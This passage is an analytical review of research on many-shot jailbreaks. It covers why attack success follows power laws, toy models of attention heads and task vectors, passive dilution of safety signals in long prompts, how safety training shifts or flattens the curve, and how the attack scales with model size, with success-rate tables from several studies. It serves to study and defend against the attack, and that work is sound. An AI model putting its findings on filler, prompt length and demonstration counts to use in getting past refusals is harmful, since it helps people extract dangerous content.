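Let $v$ be the average over all possible demonstrations and $S$ their covariance, which describes how much they vary. The error in the head's output is $\varepsilon_n = h_n - v$. It has mean zero and covariance $S/n$, so it shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

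The later layers combine the head's output with the final question $x$, and the attack succeeds with probability $f(x + h_n)$. For small errors, a Taylor expansion approximates this probability:

$$f(x + v + \varepsilon_n) \approx f(x+v) + \nabla f \cdot \varepsilon_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_n^\top H\,\varepsilon_n$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ describes the slope of $f$ at $x + v$, and the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. In the average over many random prompts, the slope term disappears because positive and negative errors cancel out. The curvature term remains, because it depends on the squared size of the errors:

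$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+h_n)\big] \approx f(x+v) + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(HS)}{2n}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(HS)$ is a single number that combines the curvature with the variation among demonstrations. (Anil and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the exponent.) The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. If that limit is above zero, the negative log-probability approaches its own limit with the same exponent.

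As a one-dimensional example of what extra demonstrations do, suppose each demonstration contributes 1 or 3 with equal probability, the head outputs the average contribution $h$, and the attack succeeds with probability $f(h) = 0.6h - 0.1h^2$. At the expected contribution of 2, the success rate is 0.8. With one demonstration, the head outputs 1 or 3, so the success rate is 0.5 or 0.9, which averages 0.7. The average success rate rises to 0.75 with two demonstrations, 0.79 with ten, and 0.799 with a hundred. With $n$ demonstrations, it is $0.1/n$ below 0.8.

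The head's expected output is 2 however many demonstrations there are, so adding more makes the task vector less noisy but no larger. This is a weakness of the toy model as an explanation of jailbreaks, because a single demonstration already provides most of the effect in the example, whereas Claude 2.0 needed dozens. The formula also doesn't guarantee that adding demonstrations helps. If the curvature were positive, noise would raise the average success rate, so adding demonstrations would lower it.

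### Attention left on the start token

Anil and colleagues suggest another possible source of the power law, which does make the task vector stronger. A language model's input begins with a special start token, and an attention head gives some of its attention to that token as well as to the demonstrations. If each demonstration has a weight of 1 and the start token has a weight of $w$, the head's average output is

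$$h_n = \frac{n}{n+w}\,v + \frac{w}{n+w}\,v_{\text{start}}$$

where $v_{\text{start}}$ is what the head would copy from the start token alone. With $w = 20$, the shares are:

| Demonstrations | Share on demonstrations | Share on start token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 90% | 10% |

If the start token contributes almost nothing, the task vector keeps its direction but becomes 4.5 times as strong between 5 and 180 demonstrations. This could help explain why Claude 2.0's compliance kept rising well beyond about 30 demonstrations, even though the task vector seemed to settle by then on ordinary tasks. The vector's direction could settle long before its strength, because with the same weight, the share on the demonstrations would still grow from 60% at 30 demonstrations to 91% at 205.

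The value of 20 is only an illustration, and it means the head gives the start token far more attention than any single demonstration. Anil and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the start token gets less attention than each demonstration. Then $w$ is below 1, and five demonstrations already get more than 80% of the attention, so adding more can increase their share only slightly. Whether this effect matters in a many-shot jailbreak therefore depends on how much attention the relevant heads give the start token, which researchers could measure in an open model.

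Another problem for the toy model is that it gives an exponent of 1 for every model, whereas Anil and colleagues found that exponents vary with model size. The start token could account for some of this variation. Its share, $w/(n+w)$, falls slowly at first, and the curve's slope approaches −1 only when $n$ is much larger than $w$. A line fitted to the earlier part of the curve would therefore have a shallower slope. The toy model still shows that a task vector can produce a curve of roughly the right kind.

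### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent. Each further demonstration therefore still helped the attacker about as much, proportionally, as before.

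Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme, and this alone might raise the negative log-probability of an unusual answer. To check, Anil and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how even the probabilities are. The best setting lowered the intercept slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

They then trained models specifically against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they used prompts with up to ten demonstrations, followed by a harmless answer to the final request. For reinforcement learning, they let a smaller version of Claude 2.0 respond to similar prompts and penalised its harmful answers. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept had again risen, while the exponent had hardly changed. Neither method significantly changed the floor $K$.

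The power law shows how much a higher intercept costs an attacker. With $K = 0$, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given negative log-probability $L$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/a}$$

Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations by $2^{1/a}$. For a target of $L = 2$:

| Exponent $a$ | Needed when $C = 8$ | Needed when $C = 16$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
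| 0.5 | 16 | 64 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 | 16 times |

A higher intercept protects a model well if it learns slowly from context, and much less if it learns quickly. It can also be enough in practice if the attack needs a prompt too long for the context window. But as long as $a$ is positive and $K$ is below the attacker's target, the law predicts that the attack will work with enough demonstrations. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting solution would have to reduce the exponent or raise the floor.

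The in-context-learning account could explain these results. Safety training might raise the starting level by strengthening refusal but leave the attention heads that process demonstrations unchanged, as Davidson and colleagues' results suggested. Changing those heads might also be undesirable because the model needs them for harmless tasks.

At least for long answers, the exponent could stay constant even if safety training made the model learn compliance more slowly. Much of the decline in negative log-probability may come from learning the style of the demonstrations, which safety training has no particular reason to affect. Measuring the curve on only the first few words of each answer, where the model usually either complies or refuses, would reduce this problem.

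### Training that flattened the curve

Safety training can change the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks followed by appropriate answers and ordinary conversations. On prompts that demonstrated insults, training changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional demonstrations no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became flat or slightly positive on two sets of harmful questions not used in training.

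On another set of harmful questions, which resembled the training data, a slope of −0.011 remained. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 demonstrations, far more than the 48 in their longest tests. By that estimate, the training had still only delayed the attack, although by a large margin.

These results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues because the training prompts were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and up to 65 of insults, so their tests stayed within the lengths the model had seen. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Fine-tuning may teach a model to resist prompts about as long as those in its training data without removing its ability to learn from longer ones. The two studies also used different models and data, which could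 explain the difference instead. Either way, a constant exponent results from particular training methods and is not a general limit on safety training.

### Demonstrations as evidence

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in terms of belief. They assume that a model starts with a prior probability for each task it might be performing. Each demonstration then raises the probability of some tasks and lowers that of others, according to Bayes' theorem.

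With only a harmful task and a safe task, let $\rho$ be the prior probability of the harmful task. A harmful answer has probability $p_h$ under the harmful task and a lower probability $p_s$ under the safe one. After $n$ harmful demonstrations, the probability that the next answer is harmful is

$$P(n) = \frac{\rho\,p_h^{\,\kappa n+1} + (1-\rho)\,p_s^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho\,p_h^{\,\kappa n} + (1-\rho)\,p_s^{\,\kappa n}}$$

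The coefficient $\kappa$ lets a demonstration count as more or less than one piece of evidence. With no demonstrations, the formula gives an average of $p_h$ and $p_s$, weighted by the prior. As $n$ grows, the terms with $p_s$ become negligible and $P(n)$ approaches $p_h$, whatever the prior was.

Training could make the attack harder by reducing the prior $\rho$, which makes the model less inclined to take on the harmful task. It could also reduce $p_h$, so that the model performs the task less well, or $\kappa$, so that it learns less from each demonstration. Only a lower $p_h$ would reduce the final probability of a harmful answer. With a lower $\rho$, the model needs more demonstrations to reach the same final probability.

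Arora and colleagues fitted a version of this law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which includes safety training. They used two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a new set of many-shot jailbreaks. The tuned model, Instruct, had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours than the base model, but with enough demonstrations the estimated probability of the unsafe task approached its maximum in both. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduced the prior on harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from context.

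This matches Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes the intercept and not the exponent. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Arora and colleagues did not observe the model's beliefs directly, but estimated the priors by fitting a formula to the probabilities of answers. They also note that Instruct generally learned better from demonstrations than the base model, but not on the jailbreak data. Tuning might therefore have had some effect on learning from jailbreak demonstrations, although a lower prior could also produce that difference.

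Experiments on small models with known training data show that training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources, each with its own statistical pattern, and then fine-tuned them on sequences from one source only. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly shifted the prior towards that source, and larger models needed more of it for the same shift. Direct preference optimization, the method that changed how OLMo responded to harmless demonstrations, also changed how well the models predicted sequences from every source, including the one it was supposed to favour. After this training, none of the laws fitted as well as before.

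The Bayesian law and the power law also imply different delays from safety training. Suppose that under the Bayesian law each demonstration doubles the odds of the harmful task. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,024, ten demonstrations make both tasks equally likely. If training reduces the odds by another factor of 1,024, the attacker needs 20. That training would add ten demonstrations whatever the prior odds, whereas doubling the intercept of the power law multiplies the number needed. Developers who relied on the power law could therefore overestimate how much protection they had gained.

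### Evidence that counts for less and less

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues add steering to the Bayesian description. In their model, demonstrations provide evidence for a persona, while steering (adding a vector to the residual stream) changes the prior. Both affect the log-odds of a persona-like answer:

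$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + s\,m + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial inclination, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $s$ is the model's sensitivity to it, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they count. The discount $\alpha$ makes each new demonstration count for less than the one before. It is not the exponent in Anil and colleagues' power law.

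This discount changes how many extra demonstrations a lower prior requires. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that evidence grows with the square root of $N$, and that each unit of evidence doubles the odds. With prior odds of 1 to 1,024, the model needs ten units to reach even odds, or 100 demonstrations. If the prior odds are lower by another factor of 1,024, it needs 20 units, or 400 demonstrations. Lowering the prior now multiplies the number of demonstrations the attacker needs, much as in the power law.

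Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. The model answered yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathic, narcissistic and nihilistic ones. The researchers computed each steering vector from a difference between average internal states, as Arditi and colleagues did for the refusal direction. The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted the number of demonstrations at which the model would switch to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

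Steering against a persona shifted the curve to the right without changing its shape, so the model needed more demonstrations to adopt the persona. This is what we would expect from Anil and colleagues' results if safety training acted like a permanent steering vector. It also makes "outweighing" refusal more concrete, because demonstrations and steering contribute to the same sum, and the larger contribution determines the answer.

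However, the result doesn't show that demonstrations create a vector of their own. A model's final layer converts the residual stream into log-odds almost linearly, so many kinds of contribution could add up in this way, including those from heads that use each demonstration separately. The model also wouldn't normally refuse the questions tested, and choosing yes over no may involve different components from choosing an answer over a refusal.

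Another experiment by Bigelow and colleagues complicates the idea that a compliance vector improves with more demonstrations. They extracted steering vectors from prompts with several demonstrations and scaled them to the same length as vectors from single questions. The vectors from the longer prompts had a weaker effect, and the researchers could not explain why. If demonstrations helped mainly by making a task vector longer, scaling would have removed that advantage, but it wouldn't explain the weaker effect. The long prompts may have added information unrelated to the persona. Steering also worked only in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some other models.

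### Many mechanisms, similar curves

Fitting the observed curve would be strong evidence for a mechanism if no other mechanism could produce that curve. Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with three others on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The bounded power law, also from Anil and colleagues, replaces $n^{-a}$ with $(1 + n/n_c)^{-a}$, so it is finite when there are no demonstrations. The logistic law is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of $n$. The errors below are relative to the average probability. The last column comes from the small artificial models, where each law was used to predict a whole curve from its first 5%.

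| Law | Error on real models | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.049 |

On the real models, most differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which would be useful for forecasting attacks, but that test used only artificial data. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

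Arora and colleagues do argue that laws with finite values at both ends fit real models better, and that the toy model of Anil and colleagues must be wrong because it produces only an ordinary power law. The small differences in the table hardly support such a firm conclusion. The argument also overlooks the start token, whose share of attention, $w/(n+w)$, equals $(1 + n/w)^{-1}$, a bounded power law with an exponent of 1. If the negative log-probability depended roughly linearly on the head's output, the toy model would produce a bounded power law, which Arora and colleagues say it can't.

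A power law can also come from averaging over requests, without any single request following one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied attacks that try the same request repeatedly and succeed if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $m$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^m$, which falls exponentially. But requests differ in difficulty. If their values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

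$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

For large $m$, this is a power law with an exponent of 1. The easy requests succeed quickly, and the average then depends on an ever smaller group of hard ones. In data on 159 harmful requests, Schaeffer and colleagues found the expected exponential decline for each request and a power law for the average in most models. Llama 3 8B's failure rate fell faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

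*Escaping Alignment* (2026) calls this pattern a "fake power-law" and shows that, for any finite set of requests, the curve eventually becomes exponential because the hardest request comes to dominate the average. This change happens later for larger sets.

These results don't transfer directly, because repeated attempts are independent, whereas a model reads all the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt together. But Anil and colleagues also averaged over requests. If the negative log-probability for each request fell exponentially with the number of demonstrations, at rates spread evenly from very slow to fast, the average would again fall roughly as $1/n$. The exponent would then reflect the mixture of requests as well as the speed of learning. Plotting a separate curve for each request would show whether this happens.

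Even a power law for every single request wouldn't identify the mechanism. In the formula for the start token, $w$ could equally be the weight of whatever text normally triggers refusal. That text's share of attention, $w/(n+w)$, would then shrink along the same curve by passive dilution as the prompt grew, whether or not the model had learned a task. The similar curves for harmful and harmless tasks therefore fit the in-context-learning account, but they don't show that a task vector or any particular set of heads is responsible.

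Measuring how ablation changes the curve would be more informative than fitting more formulas to it. If function-vector heads carry what the model learns from harmful demonstrations, disabling them should flatten the curve. Disabling components that only affect how readily the model refuses should shift the curve's starting level and leave its slope mostly unchanged.

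## Could long prompts merely dilute the model's safety signals?

A long prompt might defeat refusal without teaching the model anything. This hypothesis, passive dilution, starts from the fact that each attention head has a fixed budget. If the current token gives token $j$ a relevance score of $z_j$, the attention weight on that token is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and all the weights add up to 1. Every new token adds a positive term to the denominator. If the other scores stay the same, each earlier token loses weight, including the words that make a request recognisably harmful and any safety instruction at the start of the chat.

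Chat models answer most requests and refuse only when something triggers a refusal. If the trigger becomes too weak, the model answers. Dilution could therefore explain why refusal sometimes fails in long prompts that contain no demonstrations, which the in-context-learning account can't.

However, a fixed attention budget doesn't guarantee dilution. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that overlook safety constraints during long tasks, points out that added text can change the scores, so attention to safety-relevant text need not fall. Large differences in score also limit dilution. A word that scores 10 points above ordinary filler gets about 22,000 times the weight of a filler token, so a thousand filler tokens would take less than 5% of its attention.

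*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) argues that attention weakens with distance in models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. Safety instructions at the start of a prompt would then get less attention as the text grows. But in a many-shot jailbreak, the harmful request comes right before the answer. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models give extra attention to the beginning and end of the context regardless of relevance. The demonstrations mostly occupy the middle, where they should be least able to draw attention away from the request.

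### One formula for both hypotheses

A simplified formula can represent both explanations. Suppose a single attention head gives a total weight of $w$ to safety-relevant tokens and a weight of 1 to each of $n$ demonstrations. The safety tokens contribute $s$ towards refusal, and each demonstration contributes $c$ towards compliance. The refusal margin is the weighted average:

$$M(n) = \frac{w s - n c}{n + w}$$

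Under pure dilution, $c$ is zero. With $w = 20$ and $s = 1$, the margin is:

| Demonstrations | Pure dilution ($c = 0$) | Demonstrations push towards compliance ($c = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 205 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

Pure dilution shrinks the margin toward zero but never makes it negative. Dilution alone therefore couldn't jailbreak a model that refuses whenever the margin is positive, but it could jailbreak one that complies by default and refuses only when the margin is above some positive threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, pure dilution produces compliance at 80 demonstrations, the same number at which the margin reaches zero with $c = 0.25$. A curve of success rates against the number of demonstrations is therefore not enough to distinguish these two cases.

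Both effects could also operate at once. With a threshold of 0.2 and $c = 0.25$, the model would start to comply at 36 demonstrations, much earlier than with either effect alone. Varying the content of the added text can help separate the two effects.

### Essays and nonsense as filler

Kim and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this kind and concluded that context length is the main factor in whether attacks succeed. Besides harmful and harmless question-answer pairs, they filled prompts with essays and with "lorem ipsum", meaningless text that resembles Latin. All these prompts also contained the instruction encouraging the model to misbehave. With that instruction and no filler, the attack succeeded on about 2% of the 50 harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, 3% in Llama-3.1-70B and 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. With filler, the success rates in per cent were:

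| Filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 8K tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128K | Llama-3.1-70B, 8K | Llama-3.1-70B, 128K | Qwen2.5-7B, 8K | Qwen2.5-7B, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 85 | 4 | 87 |
| Harmless pairs | 6 | 2 | 45 | 33 | 0 | 71 |
| Essays | 44 | 0 | 91 | 15 | 2 | 68 |
| Meaningless text | 21 | 5 | 56 | 95 | 2 | 18 |

Neither the essays nor the meaningless text shows an assistant complying with anything, so a model can't learn compliance from them. Yet both kinds of filler greatly increased the success rate in Llama-3.1-70B. In-context learning therefore can't explain every case where a model fails to refuse in a long prompt, though it could still explain the failures that harmful demonstrations cause.

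Dilution doesn't fit the rest of the table well. If it were the cause, longer filler should always weaken refusal, but in Llama-3.1-70B the success rate with essays fell from 91% at 8,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000. In the same model, a single harmless pair of about 250 tokens raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, 256 pairs reduced it to zero, and 512 brought it back to 33%. One short pair can hardly have taken up much of the model's attention, and adding more pairs shouldn't have restored refusal.

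The instruction to misbehave may be part of the reason. Filler takes attention from that instruction as well as from the request, so the attack could weaken as the prompt grows. This might explain the fall but not the initial jump. Kim and colleagues tested harmless and meaningless filler only alongside this instruction, so it is unclear whether such filler would stop the model from refusing by itself.

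Content also mattered at a fixed length. At 128,000 tokens, meaningless text was far more effective than essays in Llama-3.1-70B, but the opposite was true in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither hypothesis predicts this reversal, which may have more to do with how each model breaks down near the end of its context window.

The best evidence for an effect of length comes from the harmful pairs. When Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with them, the attack on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on 88% of requests with 128 long pairs, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. A sixteenfold difference in the number of pairs therefore had little effect at that length. With 128 medium pairs, or about 32,000 tokens, the rate was only 4%. But 128 short pairs, or about 8,000 tokens, gave 68%, so the success rate doesn't rise steadily with length.

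At the longest lengths, with an ordinary, helpful instruction, doubling the harmful pairs from 256 to 512 raised the success rate from 4% to 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B. With the values used above, pure dilution would reduce the refusal margin only from 0.07 to 0.04 over the same range. Most requests would need a threshold within that narrow interval to produce such a jump. The success rate stayed at zero in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

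### Opposite results from the same model

Kim and colleagues and Dai and Patel reached opposite conclusions about harmless demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

The success rates also make length an unlikely explanation. In Kim and colleagues' data, success in Llama-3.1-8B rose to 22% with eight harmless pairs (about 2,000 tokens), then fell to 6% with 32 and zero with 128. Dai and Patel's prompts covered much of the same range of lengths. The two studies' results conflict mainly for the first few pairs. After that, adding harmless pairs made the model less compliant in both.

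The choice of requests could explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues left out requests that models answered under an ordinary instruction, so Llama-3.1-8B complied with only about one request in 50 before they added any filler. Compliance was already too low for harmless pairs to reduce it much. Dai and Patel kept such requests, and Llama answered about a third of their test set without demonstrations.

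The two studies also scored responses differently. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a response was harmful, while Dai and Patel counted anything other than a refusal as compliance. This difference could change the measured rates, but it probably doesn't explain a rise from 2% to 22% within one study that used the same judge throughout.

The instruction to misbehave remains the most likely cause of that rise. The format could also have caused it, because Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers in plain text while Dai and Patel used real chat turns. Adding only the instruction to Dai and Patel's prompts would show whether it reverses the effect of harmless demonstrations.

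In Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama complied less often with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations than with none. For the formula to reproduce this with $s = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, each harmless demonstration would have to contribute more than 1.4 towards refusal, more than the safety tokens themselves do. It seems more likely that several heads contribute separately, which a formula with one head can't represent.

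Kim and colleagues also raise a problem with measuring probabilities instead of responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-probability of harmful answers fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They note that this measure tends to fall in longer contexts anyway. Part of the power law that Anil and colleagues observed could therefore reflect prompt length rather than a growing tendency to comply.

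### Long contexts without an attack

Tests without demonstrations or a hostile instruction have had mixed results. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents accompanying a request grew longer. In the other models, the documents' relevance seemed to matter more than their length. Llama 3.1 may therefore be unusually sensitive to length, which would limit how far Kim and colleagues' results for it apply to other models.

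AI agents show even less consistency. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya and colleagues found that 200,000 tokens of random padding increased GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell by at least half, while GPT-5's stayed very high at every length tested. Dilution doesn't predict GPT-4.1-nano's increase unless the extra refusals were unrelated to safety, and the researchers suspect that some were.

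The decrease in Grok 4 Fast isn't clear evidence for dilution either, because the agent also stopped completing harmless tasks at that length. It may have lost track of the task. The padding in these tests came after the task, but the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak come before the final request. Padding before the task reduced performance less, so the results probably overstate how much length alone would contribute to a many-shot jailbreak.

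### Refusal signals inside chat models

If long prompts dilute safety signals, long harmless text should weaken the safety signal inside the model, even if the model still refuses. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found a weaker refusal signal in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B when harmful prompts contained more harmless reasoning text. However, reasoning text might also change how the model approaches the request, so it isn't neutral filler.

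Up to 128 harmful demonstrations barely affect GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour. If they also weaken its refusal signal, enough of the signal must remain for the model to refuse, so a drop in the signal is not sufficient for a jailbreak. Researchers would have to measure how far the signal falls and how far it can fall before the model complies.

Information about harm can also be present in one part of a prompt and missing at the end. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, detected no harm at the final token. In 279 cases across three models, the original harmful request was still identifiable in the prompt, and the same probe detected harm at the words of the request every time. The models had apparently represented the harm, but the signal didn't reach the position where the answer begins.

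Dilution could cause this loss, but so could the attacker's wording around the request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found that attention moved away from the harmful request during several kinds of jailbreak. Harmful demonstrations might draw attention because they are relevant to the request, not just because they take up space. Lower attention to the request therefore supports dilution only if unrelated text of the same length has a similar effect.

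Safety instructions written into the prompt may be easier to dilute than refusal learned in training. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a safety instruction protected models well in short contexts but became less effective as padding grew. Eventually, models with the instruction did worse than models without one. Dilution could explain why the instruction stopped helping, but not why it became harmful.

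### Harmful passages in a haystack

The clearest internal evidence for dilution comes from guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to about 32,000 words, and tested 15 guard configurations. Between the shortest and longest texts, detection of harmful passages fell by 50 percentage points on average, while accuracy on safe passages hardly changed.

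To separate dilution from length, they also filled texts of the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with this filler, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia filler. Most of the loss with Wikipedia filler therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, though length also had some effect.

In six of the guard models, Chen, Wu and Hu measured attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict. With Wikipedia filler, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". With repeated harmful text, attention to that text rose. Attention, scores and detection were still linked after the researchers statistically controlled for length.

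Attention fell by a much smaller factor than the 128-fold growth of the text. At every length, some heads attended far more densely to the harmful passage than to the filler, which partly compensated for the added text. Increasing those heads' attention to the passage improved detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, while removing the filler improved it by 22.5 points. Weak attention in these heads therefore contributes to the failures but probably isn't the main cause.

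Guard models are useful for studying dilution, but detecting harmful text is a different task from deciding how to answer a user. Their average detection rate for many-shot jailbreaks fell from 93% to 39% as the prompts grew from 4,000 to 64,000 in length. A shrinking share of harmful text probably doesn't fully explain this drop, because most of a many-shot prompt is harmful, which makes it more like the repeated harmful text than the Wikipedia test.

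One of the six guards, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, gave no valid verdict in 88% of its responses to these attacks. Chen, Wu and Hu attribute this to the demonstrations taking over the guard's output. The guard may have continued the pattern in the prompt instead of classifying the text. Losing attention to the harmful content would not be enough to explain that behavior.

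## Does faster attack scaling in larger models favour task representations over dilution?

Larger language models usually learn more from examples in a prompt than smaller ones do. If many-shot jailbreaks rely on the same ability, each extra demonstration should help an attacker more against a larger model. Passive dilution gives no obvious reason to expect this, because a hundred demonstrations take up the same share of the prompt at any model size. Faster attack scaling in larger models might therefore favour task representations over dilution, even without ablations.

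### The Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues attacked models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and fitted a power law to each. The larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their power laws had larger exponents.

A modest difference in the exponent has a large effect. Suppose two models both start with $C = 4$ and have no floor ($K = 0$), and the attacker wants a negative log-probability of 1, which is a probability of 37%. The number of demonstrations needed is $4^{1/a}$, or about 102 for an exponent of 0.3 and 16 for an exponent of 0.5. The probability of the harmful answer would be:

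| Exponent | 1 demonstration | 16 demonstrations | 102 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 67% |

A model can need fewer demonstrations without learning faster. A model with an exponent of 0.3 would also reach the target at 16 demonstrations if it started at 2.3 instead of 4, perhaps because its safety training was less effective. The larger exponents are therefore the more interesting result for the question of mechanism.

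### A law with the same exponent at every size

An appendix to the same paper complicates this result. Anil and colleagues also studied an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On two harmless benchmarks, they found some evidence for a law in which the number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $N$ have separate effects:

$$-\log P = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K(N)$$

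Only the floor $K(N)$ depends on the model's size. A larger model does better by the same amount at every prompt length, but it doesn't learn faster from additional examples. This law accurately fit the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It didn't seem to hold for the psychopathy test.

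A difference in floors can look like a difference in exponents. Suppose a large model follows $4n^{-0.5}$ and a small one follows $4n^{-0.5} + 1$. Between 1 and 64 demonstrations, the large model falls from 4 to 0.5 and the small one from 5 to 1.5. On a log-log plot, a straight line through each pair of points has a slope of −0.5 for the large model and −0.29 for the small one, even though the term that depends on $n$ is the same in both. Some of the difference among the Claude 2.0 models could have arisen this way if the fits didn't capture their floors well.

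The appendix also weakens the parallel between harmful and harmless tasks. The argument from size is most convincing if larger models learn both kinds faster. In the older family, a law with a constant exponent fit two harmless tasks but not the test of an undesirable trait. This doesn't show that larger models learned the trait faster, since the law could have failed for another reason. The GSM8K prompts also had at most 16 examples, which is few for estimating an exponent.

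### Different trends in open models

Newer experiments on open models don't consistently reproduce the Claude 2.0 trend. Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts images and text. For text attacks, the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded was:

| Model | No demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 12 | Change in odds from 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
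| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 71.6 | × 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 63.1 | × 4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 61.7 | × 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 20.8 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 60.3 | × 5.8 |

The larger models were safer at every number of demonstrations. To reach a 50% success rate, the attacker needed at most four demonstrations against the smallest model but more than eight against the largest, the reverse of the Claude 2.0 result. But the demonstrations had a greater effect on the two largest models, whose odds of a harmful answer rose almost sixfold. Larger models may therefore start with stronger refusal and also learn more from the demonstrations.

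Even this greater effect is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues spread the demonstrations over separate chat turns, going from one to eight raised the success rate by 29 percentage points in the 2B model, 23 in the 8B and 27 in the 30B. They had also optimised the wording or images of the attacks, so the results combine learning from demonstrations with sensitivity to those changes. The 30B model also differs from the others in more than size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

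Kim and colleagues found opposite trends in two model families. The table below gives percentage success rates for prompts with 512 question-answer pairs, or about 128,000 tokens. The first column of results is for an ordinary, helpful instruction, and the others are for the instruction that encouraged misbehaviour.

| Model | Harmful pairs, ordinary instruction | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Meaningless pairs |
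|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 87 | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78 | 85 | 33 | 76 |

With harmful pairs, the attack became much less effective as Qwen2.5 models grew, but it worked on only the largest Llama model. Taken alone, the two families would suggest opposite conclusions about how model size affects the attack.

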